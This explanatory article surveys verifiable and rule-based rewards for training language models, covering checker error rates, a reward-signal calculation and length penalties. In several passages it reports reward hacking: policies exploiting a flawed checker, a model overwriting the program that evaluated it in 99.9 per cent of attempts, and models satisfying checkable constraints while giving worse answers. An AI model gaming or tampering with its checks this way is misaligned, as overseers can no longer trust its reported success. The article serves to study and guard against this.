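The format rule may have mattered less than the accuracy rule. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes models that learned the desired format from a good prompt and accuracy rewards alone. The survey also warns that format rewards can encourage reward hacking.

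Developers still rely on this approach. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) calls verifiable rewards the dominant method of post-training for mathematical reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, says that verifiable rewards are the basis of most open reasoning models.

Program tests can also be better than an LLM judge for selecting training data. Li and colleagues created practice conversations for a coding model and used program tests to select the valid ones. The trained model averaged 34.0 on three benchmarks, up from 21.0. When an LLM judge selected the conversations instead, the average was 25.0.

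### How often are the rules wrong?

A rule-based checker can make mistakes too. As *Where the Verifier Fails* explains, a mathematics checker extracts part of the answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference. It can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it.

Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, it is correct at least 99 per cent of the time. But the checkers accept only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers on average, and only 35 to 58 per cent on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were correct. The acceptance rate also depends heavily on the checker's settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

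Code tests tend to fail in the opposite direction, by passing wrong programs when the tests are incomplete. For 28.5 per cent of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect. Proof checkers have a narrower gap. They can verify that a proof of a formal statement is valid, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

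A simple calculation shows how much these errors weaken the reward. Let m be the share of correct answers that the checker rejects and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A correct answer earns the reward with probability 1 − m and a wrong one with probability f, so the average advantage of being correct is

J = 1 − m − f.

On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. J is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, so it was 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. If the errors are random, a smaller positive J mostly slows learning. At zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

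Some models can learn despite many random errors in the reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent when all the rewards were correct. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent, so J alone doesn't predict the outcome.

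Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In another experiment, researchers altered a rule-based checker so that it accepted wrong answers whenever the word "python" appeared. Accuracy after training was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with the unaltered checker. A fixed rule with a flaw like this is as exploitable as the LLM judges that accepted a lone bracket.

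The policy must also be unable to change the check. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a model that could overwrite the program evaluating it eventually did so in 99.9 per cent of attempts and solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses an integrity audit to guard against tampering, and the audit takes precedence over the program verifier. After training with this reward, the model solved 93.5 per cent of unseen problems from DafnyBench, a benchmark of formally verified programs, up from 66.1 per cent.

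Rules may also become less accurate as policies improve. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers from stronger models. It recommends using rules alone where they reliably accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, and otherwise adding a learned checker to catch correct answers that the rules reject.

### When the user asks for a surface feature

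Word counts and keywords can be tests of success if the user asked for them. A program can check perfectly whether an answer has fewer than 100 words or contains a required phrase. But an answer can meet these requirements and still be bad in other ways.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares three pairs of OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning with such checks. In all three pairs, the later model satisfied more of the constraints but gave worse answers. This is another case of the omitted-quality problem, since the checks measured only the constraints.

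A model that follows some constraints well may not follow new ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints.

Combining code checks with a judge helps. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model with both, and the model scored 84.5 per cent on IFEval, a test of instructions that programs can check. Even there, removing the judge lowered the score to 74.7, while removing the code checks lowered it to 76.2. On another test, CFBench, removing the judge lowered the score from 72.0 to 59.0, while removing the code checks made almost no difference.

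### Using surface features to correct a judge

A surface feature can also correct a distortion that a judge misses. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues trained a model to continue stories. The model wrote much longer sentences than the human authors, so the researchers added a reward that a short program could compute.

They measured twelve features, including sentence length, paragraph count, punctuation and the variety of words. For each feature, they compared the model's value x with the value h in the human continuation of the same story:

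z = |x − h| / σ,

where σ is the feature's standard deviation across human texts. A feature got full marks if z was at most 1. Its score then fell in a straight line until z reached 4, where it stayed at a minimum value. If the human passage averaged 17 words per sentence and σ were 5, any average from 12 to 22 would get full marks, and both shorter and longer sentences would lose some.

The final reward was the rubric score multiplied by the average of the twelve feature scores. Because the scores were multiplied, a meaningless story with a rubric score of zero would get zero, whereas a weighted sum could still give it points for its commas.

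| | Human | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and surface reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Average feature score | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

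The largest distortions shrank and the rubric score didn't change. Not every feature improved, and vocabulary became slightly less varied. The unchanged score is good evidence that the correction did no obvious harm, but it doesn't show that the stories became better to read, since the version with very long sentences had also scored 8.2 on the rubrics. Li and colleagues didn't report a comparison by human readers. Like the learned rubrics, the method depends on having suitable human texts.

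### Limits and penalties on length

Length is the feature that developers most often try to control. If they know roughly how long an answer should be, they can reward answers within a range of lengths. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, the rubric gave full credit to paper sections between 88 and 115 per cent of the human original's length. Outside that range, the credit fell faster and faster, reaching zero after a further 20 per cent.

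Models that reason before answering rarely have a single target length, because a hard problem may need ten times as much reasoning as an easy one. *APR* (2026) describes several ways to discourage unnecessary reasoning. Some compare an answer's length with the lengths of others in its group, some set a fixed limit, and others adjust the penalty to the problem's difficulty.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a correct answer 1 point, a wrong one 0 and one that exceeds the maximum length −1. It then adjusts the reward for correct answers only:

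adjustment = −k · (length − average length of correct answers) / standard deviation of those lengths.

The factor k depends on the question's difficulty. If k is 0.1 and three correct answers have 200, 300 and 400 tokens, their rewards are about 1.12, 1 and 0.88. A wrong answer gets 0 even if it is short, so the policy can't increase its reward by stopping early with a wrong answer.

A hand-crafted reward may not need a complicated formula. *DLER* (2025) gives zero reward to any answer over a target length, which worked as well as or better than more elaborate penalties when the rest of the training method was the same. Changing the penalty mostly changed the balance between accuracy and length, without improving the best accuracy available at a given length.

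Whether shorter reasoning hurts depends on the task. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a small penalty proportional to length made a model more accurate and more concise on Flawed Fictions, a task with only two possible answers. The researchers expected a length penalty to be harder to balance for long-form writing. Singhal and colleagues had already run into similar trouble when a direct penalty stopped policies from learning on two of their datasets.

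*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) tested a length penalty on a policy that had learned to write more to satisfy rubrics and invented more facts as a result. The penalty began reducing the reward at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and cut it to zero at 16,000. Accuracy on CL-bench, the paper's main benchmark, fell from 24.6 to 20.9 per cent. With the penalty, the model's median reasoning length was about 4,000 tokens, half the length at which the penalty began. The policy had apparently become brief even where it had room to continue, and the researchers suggest that this hurt it on tasks that need many steps.
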